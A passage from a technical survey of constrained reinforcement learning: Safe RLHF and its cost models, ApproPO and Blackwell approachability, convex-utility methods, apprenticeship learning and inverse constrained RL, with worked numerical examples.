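Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. A single preference score must cover both helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. For example, a thorough answer to someone planning a murder is helpful to that person but harmful to others.

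Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators ranked responses once for each, and marked each response as safe or unsafe using a list of 14 kinds of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, whose score is meant to be positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Training then maximised the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, using a penalty weight that adjusted during training.

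Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 66.5% of comparisons) than when they had to give one overall preference (61.7%).

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. By the annotators' judgement, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model became more helpful. Not all of this is due to the constraint, because from the second round on, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful responses and added the prompts that succeeded to the training data.

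Comparison with fixed penalties is a better test of the constraint. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Models trained with weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated them below the model trained with the self-adjusting multiplier on both goals. Weights between 1 and 2 might have narrowed the gap.

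Training a language model usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which has a useful side effect here. Like the entropy reward, it means that each set of multipliers has a single best policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give its formula:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(S(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

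Here π₀ is the original model, S is the combined score for response y to prompt x, β is the weight on staying close to the original model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this policy exactly for a large model because there are too many possible responses.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does not train the language model. It finds the multiplier by solving a problem with one unknown, like the dual of the two-state example. The system then generates several responses to each prompt and picks the one with the best combined score. This performed almost as well as some methods that retrain the model, but generating several responses makes every answer slower or more expensive. The same multiplier can also steer a model word by word, but this is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee that the model will meet the limit.

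When developers do retrain the model, the problem of the last policy returns, because they deploy the last version. Li, Ju and Shroff illustrate the danger with a simple problem in which a policy variable and a multiplier circle the solution, a saddle point. Each update multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ is the strength of the interaction. If ασ is 0.1, the factor is only about 1.005, but after a thousand updates the distance has grown about 145-fold. Li, Ju and Shroff's remedy is to predict the next change and correct for it in advance. They prove that the last policy then converges to the best one if the algorithm can set the probability of every response directly. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on how well the network can represent the best policy and on errors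 in the estimates.

*Safe RLHF* also covers only single responses. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) extends the theory to interactions of any length. Its two algorithms learn directly from human comparisons without fitting a reward model, and the paper proves that they converge and bounds how many comparisons they need.

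### Harmless averages with harmful responses

Dai and colleagues first considered requiring every response to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average cost instead because standard methods can't easily enforce the stricter rule. As a result, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If half the responses have a cost of 2 and the other half have a cost of −3, the average is −0.5 and the model meets the limit, even though half its responses are unsafe.

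*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) found this in practice. Near the end of training with *Safe RLHF*, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe. The paper replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging, so safe responses no longer offset unsafe ones. In the example, the average becomes 1 and the model fails the constraint. With this change, only a few responses per batch stayed unsafe. However, the new average can never be below zero, so under the standard update the multiplier can rise but never fall. If the cost model wrongly flags some harmless responses, the penalty will keep growing until the language model avoids those too.

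Two papers from 2026 take other approaches. *Every Sample Counts* trains the model on examples and sets a limit for each one, so that good behaviour on one prompt can't make up for bad behaviour on another. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, and requires the new model to be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. This covers rare, severe harm that could be missed by looking only at the average, but if the reference model sometimes causes severe harm, the new one may do so just as often.

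Adjusting penalty weights during training doesn't show how confident a developer can be that the finished model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* doesn't guarantee any particular level of confidence.

### When the harm score is wrong

In a grid world, the program can check directly whether the agent is standing in lava, but for a language model, the harm score comes from a learned model, which makes mistakes. The cost models of Dai and colleagues correctly classified 85% to 96% of responses as safe or unsafe, and identified the more harmful of two responses 70% to 76% of the time.

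*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that a harm scorer needs different abilities at different points in training. Improving the policy only requires the score to rank a more harmful response above a less harmful one. Updating the multiplier requires the average score to match the true rate of harm. A scorer can rank responses well but get the average wrong. For instance, squaring every probability leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the average.

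If the scorer's average is too high by b and the limit is ε, the multiplier can settle only when the true rate is ε − b. Suppose the limit is 10%:

| Scorer's error | True rate at which the multiplier settles | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | The limit works as intended |
| 5 points too low | 15% | The model causes more harm than the designer allowed |
| 16 points too high | −6%, which is impossible | The multiplier rises to its cap |

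If the scorer gives such low scores that the untrained model already seems to meet the limit, the multiplier stays at zero and the constraint has no effect.

Han found the third case when he trained a small model to answer questions about images, with limits of 10% on helping with harmful requests and 10% on refusing harmless ones. The scorer was an open model with no special training for the job. By its scores, the trained model refused 18% of harmless requests, when the true figure was 2%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the trained model to refuse less, which undermined the limit on harm.

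The remedy was to label some responses from training and use the labels to correct the scorer's averages. About 200 labels per question reduced the error to around one percentage point. Han applied the correction to the penalty and the multiplier update but kept the original scores in the main reward, where small differences between responses are useful.

Han also had to deal with a quirk of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training language models. GRPO generates several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses to a harmful request have harm scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and the combined reward is 1 − (1 + λ) × harm. With λ = 0 the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. With λ = 3 they are 0.6, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.2. GRPO rescales both sets to 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the multiplier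 has no effect. In Han's runs with this fault, the multiplier climbed above 3 and the model ended up slightly more harmful than when trained with no limit.

When several rewards and costs vary within a group, the rescaling distorts the multipliers instead of cancelling them. Raising one multiplier changes the standard deviation that divides every term, so it also changes the influence of the reward and the other limits. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) solve this by rescaling the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights. In a grid world, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, agents trained this way kept to their limits better and did at least as well at the task. The method no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian, because separate rescaling discards the relative sizes of the reward and the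 costs.

Han used this form of GRPO and tested the results on 1,037 new prompts designed to elicit harm. All the figures are averages of three runs:

| Training | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with the original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with corrected averages | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The reduction in harm was consistent across the three runs, but the model also refused more of the 100 harmless requests that looked risky. Han also tried a fixed harm penalty with a simpler form of GRPO. A penalty of 2 left 9.7% of responses harmful, compared with 7.1% for a corrected multiplier that settled at 2.09, but each was run only once.

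Even with an accurate score, training enforces the limit on harm only for the prompts it uses. With a well-calibrated scorer, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% harmful responses on the new prompts. Each tighter limit reduced harm, but the share of harmful responses still exceeded the 5% limit.

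## Training towards any convex target set

The methods of the previous section need a separate limit for each cost, so they can't handle a requirement such as visiting all parts of a grid almost evenly. Miryoosefi and colleagues designed approachability-based policy optimisation (ApproPO), which works for any convex target set. It trains the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning in rounds, changes the reward after each round, and returns a probability distribution over the policies it has found.

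### Turning a distance into a reward

Let z be the measurement vector and C the target set. The feasibility problem is to find a mixed policy whose total z lies in C. ApproPO looks for the mixed policy whose total z is closest to C, so it still returns a policy if none reaches C.

Suppose the target in the two-state environment is equal expected use of both actions. Each step returns the vector (1, 0) if the agent takes a1 and (0, 1) if it takes a2. The target set is the line on which the two expected totals are equal.

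| Policy | Expected total | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|
| π11 | (10, 0) | 7.07 |
| π12 | (5.26, 4.74) | 0.37 |
| π21 | (4.74, 5.26) | 0.37 |
| π22 | (0, 10) | 7.07 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't minimise a distance, because a distance is not a sum of rewards. But if C is a convex cone, the distance is the largest of many such sums. A cone contains the sum of any two of its points and every non-negative multiple of each point. A line through the origin is one example. For any point x,

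dist(x, C) = the maximum of λ · x over all vectors λ in Λ

Here Λ contains every vector of length at most 1 whose dot product with each point of C is zero or negative. These vectors point away from C or at right angles to it.

The formula holds because λ · x equals λ · (x − p) + λ · p, where p is the point of C nearest to x. The first term is at most the length of x − p, which is the distance from x to C, and the second is at most zero, so λ · x is at most the distance. It equals the distance when λ is the unit vector pointing from p to x. For π11, x is (10, 0), p is (5, 5) and the best λ is (0.71, −0.71), which gives a distance of 7.07.

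For a fixed λ, the dot product of λ with the policy's total is the sum of λ · z over the steps. An agent that maximises the sum of the rewards −λ · z therefore moves its total as far as it can against the direction λ.

### A game between directions and policies

The search for the closest policy is now a game. One player chooses a mixed policy and the other chooses a direction λ. The policy player loses, and the direction player gains, λ times the policy's total. If the policy player moves first, it should choose the mixed policy that minimizes its largest possible loss, which is the distance from C. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the value of the game is the same if the direction player moves first. This order is much easier for the policy player because it then faces a single known reward.

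Each round of ApproPO has five steps:

1. Take the current direction λ, which is zero in the first round.
2. Use any reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that maximises the total of −λ · z.
3. Run this policy and estimate its total measurements, ẑ.
4. Add η · ẑ to λ, where η is a small step size.
5. Subtract from the result its nearest point in C. If what remains is longer than 1, shorten it to 1. This puts λ back in Λ.

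After T rounds, ApproPO returns the mixed policy that gives each of the T policies an equal chance.

Here are the first four of 100 rounds in the example, with a step size of 0.01. The agent breaks ties by choosing π11.

| Round | λ | Reward for a1 | Reward for a2 | Policy | Average total so far | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | π11 | (10, 0) | 7.07 |
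| 2 | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.05 | 0.05 | π22 | (5, 5) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | π11 | (6.67, 3.33) | 2.36 |
| 4 | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.05 | 0.05 | π22 | (5, 5) | 0 |

After round 1, step 4 gives (0.1, 0). The nearest point on the line is (0.05, 0.05), so step 5 leaves (0.05, −0.05). After round 2, step 4 gives (0.05, 0.05), which is on the line, so step 5 leaves zero. The two constant policies keep alternating, and the average is on the target after every even round.

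Each round finds either π11 or π22, and both are as far from the line as any policy can be. Only the lottery between them meets the target. The agent uses the same action throughout each episode, which a designer may not want.

The averaging works because step 4 uses online gradient descent, which is a no-regret method. Regret is how far the direction player's payoff falls short of what the best fixed direction would have received against the same policies. By the distance formula, the best fixed direction's average payoff would have been exactly the distance between the average total and C. The policy player knows λ before choosing, so it keeps the direction player's payoff in every round at or below the smallest achievable distance. The average total can therefore be further from C than necessary by at most the direction player's average regret, which shrinks towards zero.

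The direction serves the same purpose as the Lagrange multipliers in the previous section, but its length never exceeds 1, so the penalty can't keep growing when the target is unreachable. The agent also has no separate task reward, so any reward has to be included as one of the measurements.

### Blackwell's theorem

ApproPO takes its name from a theorem about repeated games that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1956. The payoff in each round is a vector, and one player wants the average payoff to end up in a set S. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls S approachable if the player has a strategy that brings the distance between the average payoff and S to zero, whatever the opponent does.

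*Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states Blackwell's theorem that a closed convex set is approachable if and only if every half-space containing it is. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the player can deal with one direction at a time. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) describes Blackwell's strategy, in which the player finds the direction from the nearest point of S to the current average and acts to push the average back towards S. The average's distance from S shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, which *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) gives as the best possible rate.

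This suits reinforcement learning because a scalar reward can only push the total in one direction. In the example, λ points in the same direction as in Blackwell's strategy after every round. Blackwell's player faces a real opponent, whereas in ApproPO the environment stays fixed and the direction player is part of the training program.

### What the bound guarantees

Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that the distance between the mixed policy's total and C is at most

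smallest achievable distance + (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁

where B is the greatest length of the measurement vector at any step.

| Term | Source of the error | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest achievable distance | The target may be out of reach | Relax the target |
| (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T | The direction player is still learning | Run more rounds |
| ε₀ | Each policy may earn up to ε₀ less than the best one for its reward | Train longer in each round |
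| 2ε₁ | Each estimated total may be wrong by up to ε₁ | Run more episodes for each estimate |

In the example, B is 1 and 1/(1 − γ) is 10. With exact policies and estimates, the bound reduces to 10/√T, which is 1 after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 10,000. The distance in the run is much smaller than this bound, at zero after even rounds and 7.07/T after odd ones.

More training rounds don't reduce the last two terms of the bound. If ε₀ is 0.5 and ε₁ is 0.1, the mixed policy may stay 0.7 away from a reachable target however long training lasts. Nobody can calculate ε₀ for a neural network, so a designer should measure the final distance rather than rely on the bound.

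The published proof assumes that no two directions in Λ are more than 1 apart. This is false when the target set is a line, because Λ contains both (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are 2 apart. The bound still holds if λ starts at zero, as it does above, because every direction is within 1 of zero.

The bound is also limited because it counts rounds, each of which requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) point out that ApproPO does not guarantee a reasonable total number of samples. Their algorithm first explores without a reward to learn how the environment behaves. It then uses the recorded data to find each round's policy, and needs only one new episode per round to estimate the measurements. In an environment with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and d measurements,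 it gets within ε of the smallest achievable distance after roughly min(d, S) · H⁴ · S · A/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many episodes.

### Targets that are not cones

Most target sets are not cones. For example, "between 2 and 8 uses of a2" allows 8 uses but not twice that many. ApproPO handles such a set by adding a measurement whose total is always a fixed number κ. In the example, the target becomes a line segment at height κ above the axis. The algorithm replaces this segment with the cone formed by all rays from the origin through it. Every policy's total is at height κ, where the cone and the original target coincide.

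Distances to the cone are slightly shorter than distances to the original set. To keep the true distance to at most 1 + δ times the distance to the cone, the designer sets κ to the length of the longest vector in C divided by √(2δ). For a target range of 2 to 8 and δ = 0.1, κ is about 18. A smaller δ makes the distances more accurate but increases κ, which slows the guaranteed progress.

The published bound for this version replaces B with B + κ, so its main term in the example is about 208/√T. This is looser than necessary because it divides κ by 1 − γ, even though the extra measurement's total is only κ. Using the actual total gives about 23/√T, which reduces the number of rounds needed to guarantee a distance of 1 from about 43,000 to about 500.

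Miryoosefi and Jin avoid the extra measurement with a more general formula for the distance:

dist(x, C) = the maximum, over all λ of length at most 1, of λ · x − (the maximum of λ · y over all y in C)

The expression measures how far x lies beyond the set in direction λ. For a target of 2 to 8 and a total of 10, the best λ is 1, and the distance is 10 − 8 = 2.

### Saving work between rounds

If the designer only wants to meet the target, the agent doesn't need the best policy in every round. When some mixed policy meets the target, then for each reward that ApproPO generates, at least one policy earns zero or more. Training in each round can therefore stop once the average reward over recent episodes gets close to zero. In round 2 of the example, π21 would have been good enough because it earns 0.03. If training runs too long without reaching zero, the program reports that the target seems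 infeasible, though the learning algorithm may have failed instead.

Miryoosefi and colleagues also store every policy they find and its estimated measurements. When λ changes, the program can calculate what each stored policy would earn without running it again. It reuses a stored policy if one earns enough, and otherwise starts training from the best one. The stored policies also help with the binary search for the highest attainable reward, because each step changes only the thresholds.

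### The Mars rover experiment

Miryoosefi and colleagues compared ApproPO with reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), the multiplier method from the previous section. In a small grid world, a rover has to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right without hitting a rock. The environment replaces one action in twenty with a random one and gives a small penalty for each step before the end. An episode ends when the rover hits a rock, reaches the goal or has taken 300 steps.

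| | RCPO | ApproPO | ApproPO with diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted probability of hitting a rock | At most 0.2 | At most 0.2 | At most 0.2 |
| Reward | As high as possible | At least −0.17 | At least −0.17 |
| Distance from even visiting of the upper-right half | Cannot express this | No limit | At most 0.12 |

ApproPO and RCPO used the same underlying learning algorithm with the same settings. Over 25 runs, both versions of ApproPO met the limit on hitting rocks and reached about the same reward as RCPO, after a similar number of samples (around 8,000 environment steps). With the diversity requirement, the rover also spread its visits more evenly.

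The experiment is small, and its setup gave ApproPO some help. The researchers set the reward threshold of −0.17 just below the reward that RCPO had achieved, so they knew it was attainable. On a new problem, a designer would have to search for a suitable threshold. The researchers also tuned the outer learning rate separately for each method and reported the best results. ApproPO was no faster than RCPO, so its main advantage here is that it can enforce the diversity requirement at all.

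### Minimising any convex function

Zahavy and colleagues extend the same game from distances to any convex function f of the rescaled occupancy measure d. Their method uses the Fenchel conjugate of f:

f*(λ) = the maximum of λ · y − f(y) over all y

A convex function is equal at every point to the highest of the flat surfaces that touch it from below. The conjugate records how high each surface is for a given slope λ, so

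f(d) = the maximum of λ · d − f*(λ) over all λ

Once λ is fixed, minimising this expression is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward −λ. A "cost player" changes λ between rounds, and the average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches the minimum of f. The reward has to change because no fixed reward can express some convex goals, as an earlier section showed.

Follow the leader, a simple rule for the cost player, sets λ to the gradient of f at the average occupancy measure so far. The gradient gives the rate at which f would increase if the agent visited each state-action pair more often. The agent therefore gets the most reward for the behaviour that would reduce f fastest.

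Suppose the goal is to visit all state-action pairs as evenly as possible. Then f is the sum of d · log d over all pairs, which is the negative of entropy, and the reward for each pair is −log d − 1. This would be infinite for a pair with no visits, so we usually add a small number to d first. If that number is 0.01 and the agent follows π11 in the first round, taking a2 in the next round gives a reward of 3.6 in either state, while taking a1 gives −0.4 in s0 and −0.3 in s1. So the agent switches to π22, and the average of the two occupancy measures has the greatest possible entropy.

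Other choices of f give familiar problems:

| Function to minimise | Reward in the next round | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the total reward | The same every time | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Half the squared distance from an expert's measure e | e minus the average d so far | Apprenticeship learning |
| Minus the entropy | −log of the average d, minus 1 | Pure exploration |
| Minus the total reward, with limits on costs | Reward minus the weighted costs | Constrained MDPs |
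| Distance from a convex set | −λ · z | The feasibility problem that ApproPO solves |
| KL divergence from an expert's measure | Higher where a classifier is less able to tell agent from expert | Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) |

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The guarantee does not extend to DIAYN, which learns a varied set of skills by training several policies to visit different states. DIAYN's reward has the same form as GAIL's, but DIAYN maximises a convex function instead of minimising one, so the game might not lead to the best set of policies.

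With suitable algorithms for both players, the error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K. Zahavy and colleagues also compare two ways of training the policy. If the agent nearly solves the learning problem in every round, the number of samples needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times as many. If it makes only one update before the reward changes, the number grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. Both rates assume the cost player is given the agent's true occupancy measure. Estimating this measure requires more samples, which could cancel out the advantage of single updates.

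### Methods that end with one policy

All these guarantees apply to averages over many policies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that deploying such a mixed policy takes a lot of memory and computation. Several recent methods therefore aim to make the last policy a good one.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, operator splitting can do this. The algorithm of Grontas and colleagues, whose check for incompatible limits appeared earlier, handles the environment and the target set in separate steps. It first solves the decision problem with an added quadratic penalty for moving away from a reference point, then projects a point calculated from the solution onto the target set. The gap between the two results determines how the reference point shifts. The quadratic penalty gives each decision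 problem only one solution, so small shifts in the reference point can't make the policy jump from one corner of the polytope to another. The occupancy measures converge without averaging.

Splitting the problem also makes large problems faster to solve. On random environments with 5,000 states, 10 actions and ten linear limits, operator splitting took about 11 seconds on a laptop. The commercial solver Gurobi took 757 seconds when the environments were densely connected, with each action able to lead to half of all states. Gurobi's solution was about 3% better, and Gurobi was faster with only 100 states. With a limit on the distance from an expert's behaviour, Gurobi ran out of memory on densely connected environments with 3,000 states, while operator splitting took about 3 seconds.

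For unknown environments, *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) points out that any smooth function of the occupancy measure is approximately linear near the current policy. The program can therefore use the function's gradient there as the reward for one small update, then recalculate it. Popular algorithms such as PPO already limit the size of their updates, so they can optimise nonlinear goals with little change. Q-learning can't do this directly, because it relies on an equation that holds only for ordinary rewards.

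ApproPO jumps between π11 and π22 because it finds the best policy for each new reward. Small updates let a single policy move gradually towards the target instead. The goal doesn't have to be convex, but if it isn't, the policy may settle at a solution that is only better than similar ones. Milosevic and Scherf also measure the size of an update by how much it changes the occupancy measure. They illustrate this in a five-by-five grid, where two policies had to differ from each other while jointly staying close to a given policy. Their method came close to the best solution, but one small example is weak evidence of how well it would work with large networks.

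A convex function of the occupancy measure is usually not convex in the policy's parameters, so an algorithm that updates the policy gradually could get stuck before it finds the best one. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) explains when gradual updates still succeed. One of its examples is cos x between 0 and 2π, excluding the endpoints. This function isn't convex in x, but substituting u = cos(x/2) turns it into 2u² − 1, which is convex in u. An algorithm that goes downhill in x therefore finds the lowest point. It would get stuck only at the excluded endpoints, where the curve is flat.

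The occupancy measure serves as u. The theory requires policies with very different parameters to have clearly different occupancy measures. Neural networks violate this condition because rearranging a network's internal units changes its parameters without changing its behaviour.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use hidden convexity to train a single policy that explores as widely as possible within a convex limit. Their algorithm minimises

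−entropy + β · (amount by which the policy exceeds the limit)²

where the second term is zero if the policy meets the limit. Each batch of episodes provides an estimate of the occupancy measure, from which the program calculates rewards for both terms. The designer has to choose β, but there is no multiplier to adjust. For finite environments, Wolf and colleagues prove that the last policy comes as close as desired to the best entropy, with an equally small expected violation. They also tested the method on two continuous-control tasks, which the proof doesn't cover.

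Many constrained methods assume that some policy meets the limits with slack. No policy can do this if the target is exactly equal use of both actions, because the target set is then a line, which has no interior. Wolf and colleagues' method requires only that some policy meets the limits. *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (2025) also finds global solutions without assuming slack, for a wider class of problems.

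### Uncertain goals and large environments

The function the designer writes down may be wrong. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the policy against the worst function in a set of plausible ones. For example, a designer who is unsure how much each measurement matters can specify a range of weights around the best guess. Constrained MDPs are a special case in which the uncertain weights are the Lagrange multipliers.

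The paper gives one algorithm for functions that are strongly concave in the uncertain weights and another for functions that are not concave. Both are proven to approach a point where no small change helps, which may not be the best policy overall. The experiments test whether training converges, using a language model with 70 million parameters and a small artificial environment. The language-model experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because its objective is linear in the uncertain weight and the proof for the first algorithm assumes strong concavity.

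Exploration is another gap, because an agent can't estimate its occupancy measure well in parts of the environment it has hardly visited. Most earlier theory assumed this problem didn't arise or covered only environments small enough to list every state in a table. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) considers larger environments in which a short list of known features describes how actions lead to new states. Its algorithm uses these features to learn a model of the environment, estimates the occupancy measure from the model, and calculates a reward from the gradient. It also adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that the agent visits unfamiliar areas.

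If the algorithm collects new episodes for every update, the number it needs grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε takes 16 times as many episodes. Reusing old episodes reduces this to four times as many, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, though an error remains that depends on the chosen class of policies. The guarantee covers limits only when they are written as penalties within the function. It also applies to a mixed policy, so the designer still has to store the whole series of policies or find a single one that behaves well enough.

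## Setting constraints from demonstrations or a trusted policy

The methods so far need someone to write down the limits or the target set. A designer who can't do that may still have recordings of a person doing the task well, or an existing policy that behaves acceptably. The agent can then match that behaviour, infer the limits behind it, or look for improvements that stay close to it.

### Matching an expert's totals

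Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the problem of writing a reward for motorway driving. A good driver balances speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but doubted that they could put a weight on each of these. They could list the things that matter, though, so they assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known measurements, called features:

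r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

The weights w are unknown but stay the same at every step. The expected total reward is therefore the same weighted sum of the features' expected discounted totals, μ(π):

J(π) = w · μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights. The difference in reward between the agent and the expert is w · (μ(π) − μ(expert)), and the size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. So if the weights have length at most 1 and the agent's totals are within ε of the expert's, its reward is within ε of the expert's.

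For example, let the two features in the two-state environment be the use of a2 in s0 and the use of a2 in s1. The expert follows π12, with totals of (0, 4.74), and the agent's totals are (0.3, 4.34), a distance of 0.5 from the expert's. Of all weights of length 1 or less, (−0.6, 0.8) put the agent furthest behind, with a score of 3.29 to the expert's 3.79.

The agent can thus match the expert's performance without finding the expert's weights. The target set is a small convex ball around the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm resembles ApproPO's game. In each round, the algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on those weights. When no weights give a margin above ε, the designer can pick a policy by inspection or use a mixed policy.

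Abbeel and Ng tested this in a driving simulator with 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car. With a discount factor of 0.9, their bound would require about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence. In practice, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the agent learned a recognisable version of each.

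In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the agent 13.3%, so matching reproduces bad behaviour as readily as good. In the careful style, the demonstrator hit nothing and the agent was in collision about 0.01% of the time. That is very close by the algorithm's measure, but at ten steps a second it means one step in collision about every 17 minutes.

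Under the guarantee, an error of 0.01 in collisions counts the same as an error of 0.01 in lane choice. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that the guarantee holds only if the scale of each feature matches how much that feature matters. If one collision is as bad as 1,000 steps in the wrong lane, an agent within 0.01 of the expert's totals could still do worse than the expert by the equivalent of 10 steps in the wrong lane. The designer therefore still has to supply rough weights through the choice of units.

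*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that different policies can also share the same totals. If the features count only how often the agent uses a1 and a2, the lottery between π11 and π22 from the previous section has the same totals as an expert who tosses a coin at every step. A separate feature for every state-action pair would make the agent match the expert's whole occupancy measure, and therefore the expert's expected return under every possible reward function. But the agent would need more demonstrations and would also copy the expert's irrelevant habits.

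An agent can also use the expert's totals as a minimum and try to beat them. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) showed that this can produce a policy substantially better than the expert's. The feature weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the designer must say in advance which direction is better for each feature (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022, *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*). Suppose an expert scores 6 for punctuality and 4 for politeness, and another policy scores 7 and 5. An agent that matches the expert would aim for 6 and 4, but one that tries to beat the expert can choose 7 and 5, which is better by 1 under any such weights. Without an expert, the method raises the lowest total as far as possible.

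Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, formulated apprenticeship learning as a linear program. In their experiments, this approach was up to 100 times faster than earlier methods, and it returned a single policy instead of a mixed one. Because the unknown in the linear program is an occupancy measure, the designer can add safety limits to the same program.

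### Inferring the limits an expert obeyed

Matching makes the agent do what the expert did, without showing which parts were compulsory. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to recover the limits themselves. As *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward and assumes no constraints, whereas ICRL takes the reward as known and infers the constraints. It models the expert's choice of trajectory τ, with total reward R(τ), like this:

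probability of τ is proportional to exp(β · R(τ)) if τ respects the limits, and is 0 otherwise

A larger β describes an expert who more reliably picks the best permitted trajectory.

An expert who passes up reward gives evidence of a constraint. Suppose β is 1 and a shortcut earns 3 more than the long way round. An unconstrained expert would take the long way only 5% of the time, so even one demonstration of it suggests that something rules out the shortcut. If the shortcut earned only 0.1 more, an unconstrained expert would take the long way 48% of the time, so one demonstration would be almost no evidence of a constraint.

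A learner that doesn't know the reward cannot tell whether an expert avoids a shortcut because the rules forbid it or because the expert dislikes it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is why ICRL methods assume the reward is observable.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what demonstrations leave undecided in the opposite case, where the learner knows the limits but not the reward. Their example has one state and two actions, a1 and a2. Action a2 earns 2 more than a1, and the expert also values randomness, measured by entropy. Without a limit, the expert would take a2 88% of the time, but a limit holds this to 75%. The learner sees 75%, which fits any advantage for a2 of 1.1 or more. Raising the reward for a2 further doesn't change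 the expert's behaviour, because the expert already takes a2 as often as the limit allows.

In general, two changes to the reward leave this kind of expert's demonstrations the same. One is potential-based shaping, described earlier. The other is adding any positive multiple of a constraint's cost, provided the expert is exactly at that constraint's limit. If the expert is below every limit, only the ambiguity from shaping remains.

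A similar ambiguity affects ICRL because a penalty can explain the same behaviour as a ban, as in the earlier example of the two paths. A penalty can also explain the same behaviour as a limit above zero. In the one-state example, a penalty of 0.9 for each a2 explains the expert's behaviour as well as the limit of 75% does. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) therefore define the whole set of constraints that fit an expert's behaviour, and design exploration to reduce the errors in the estimated costs.

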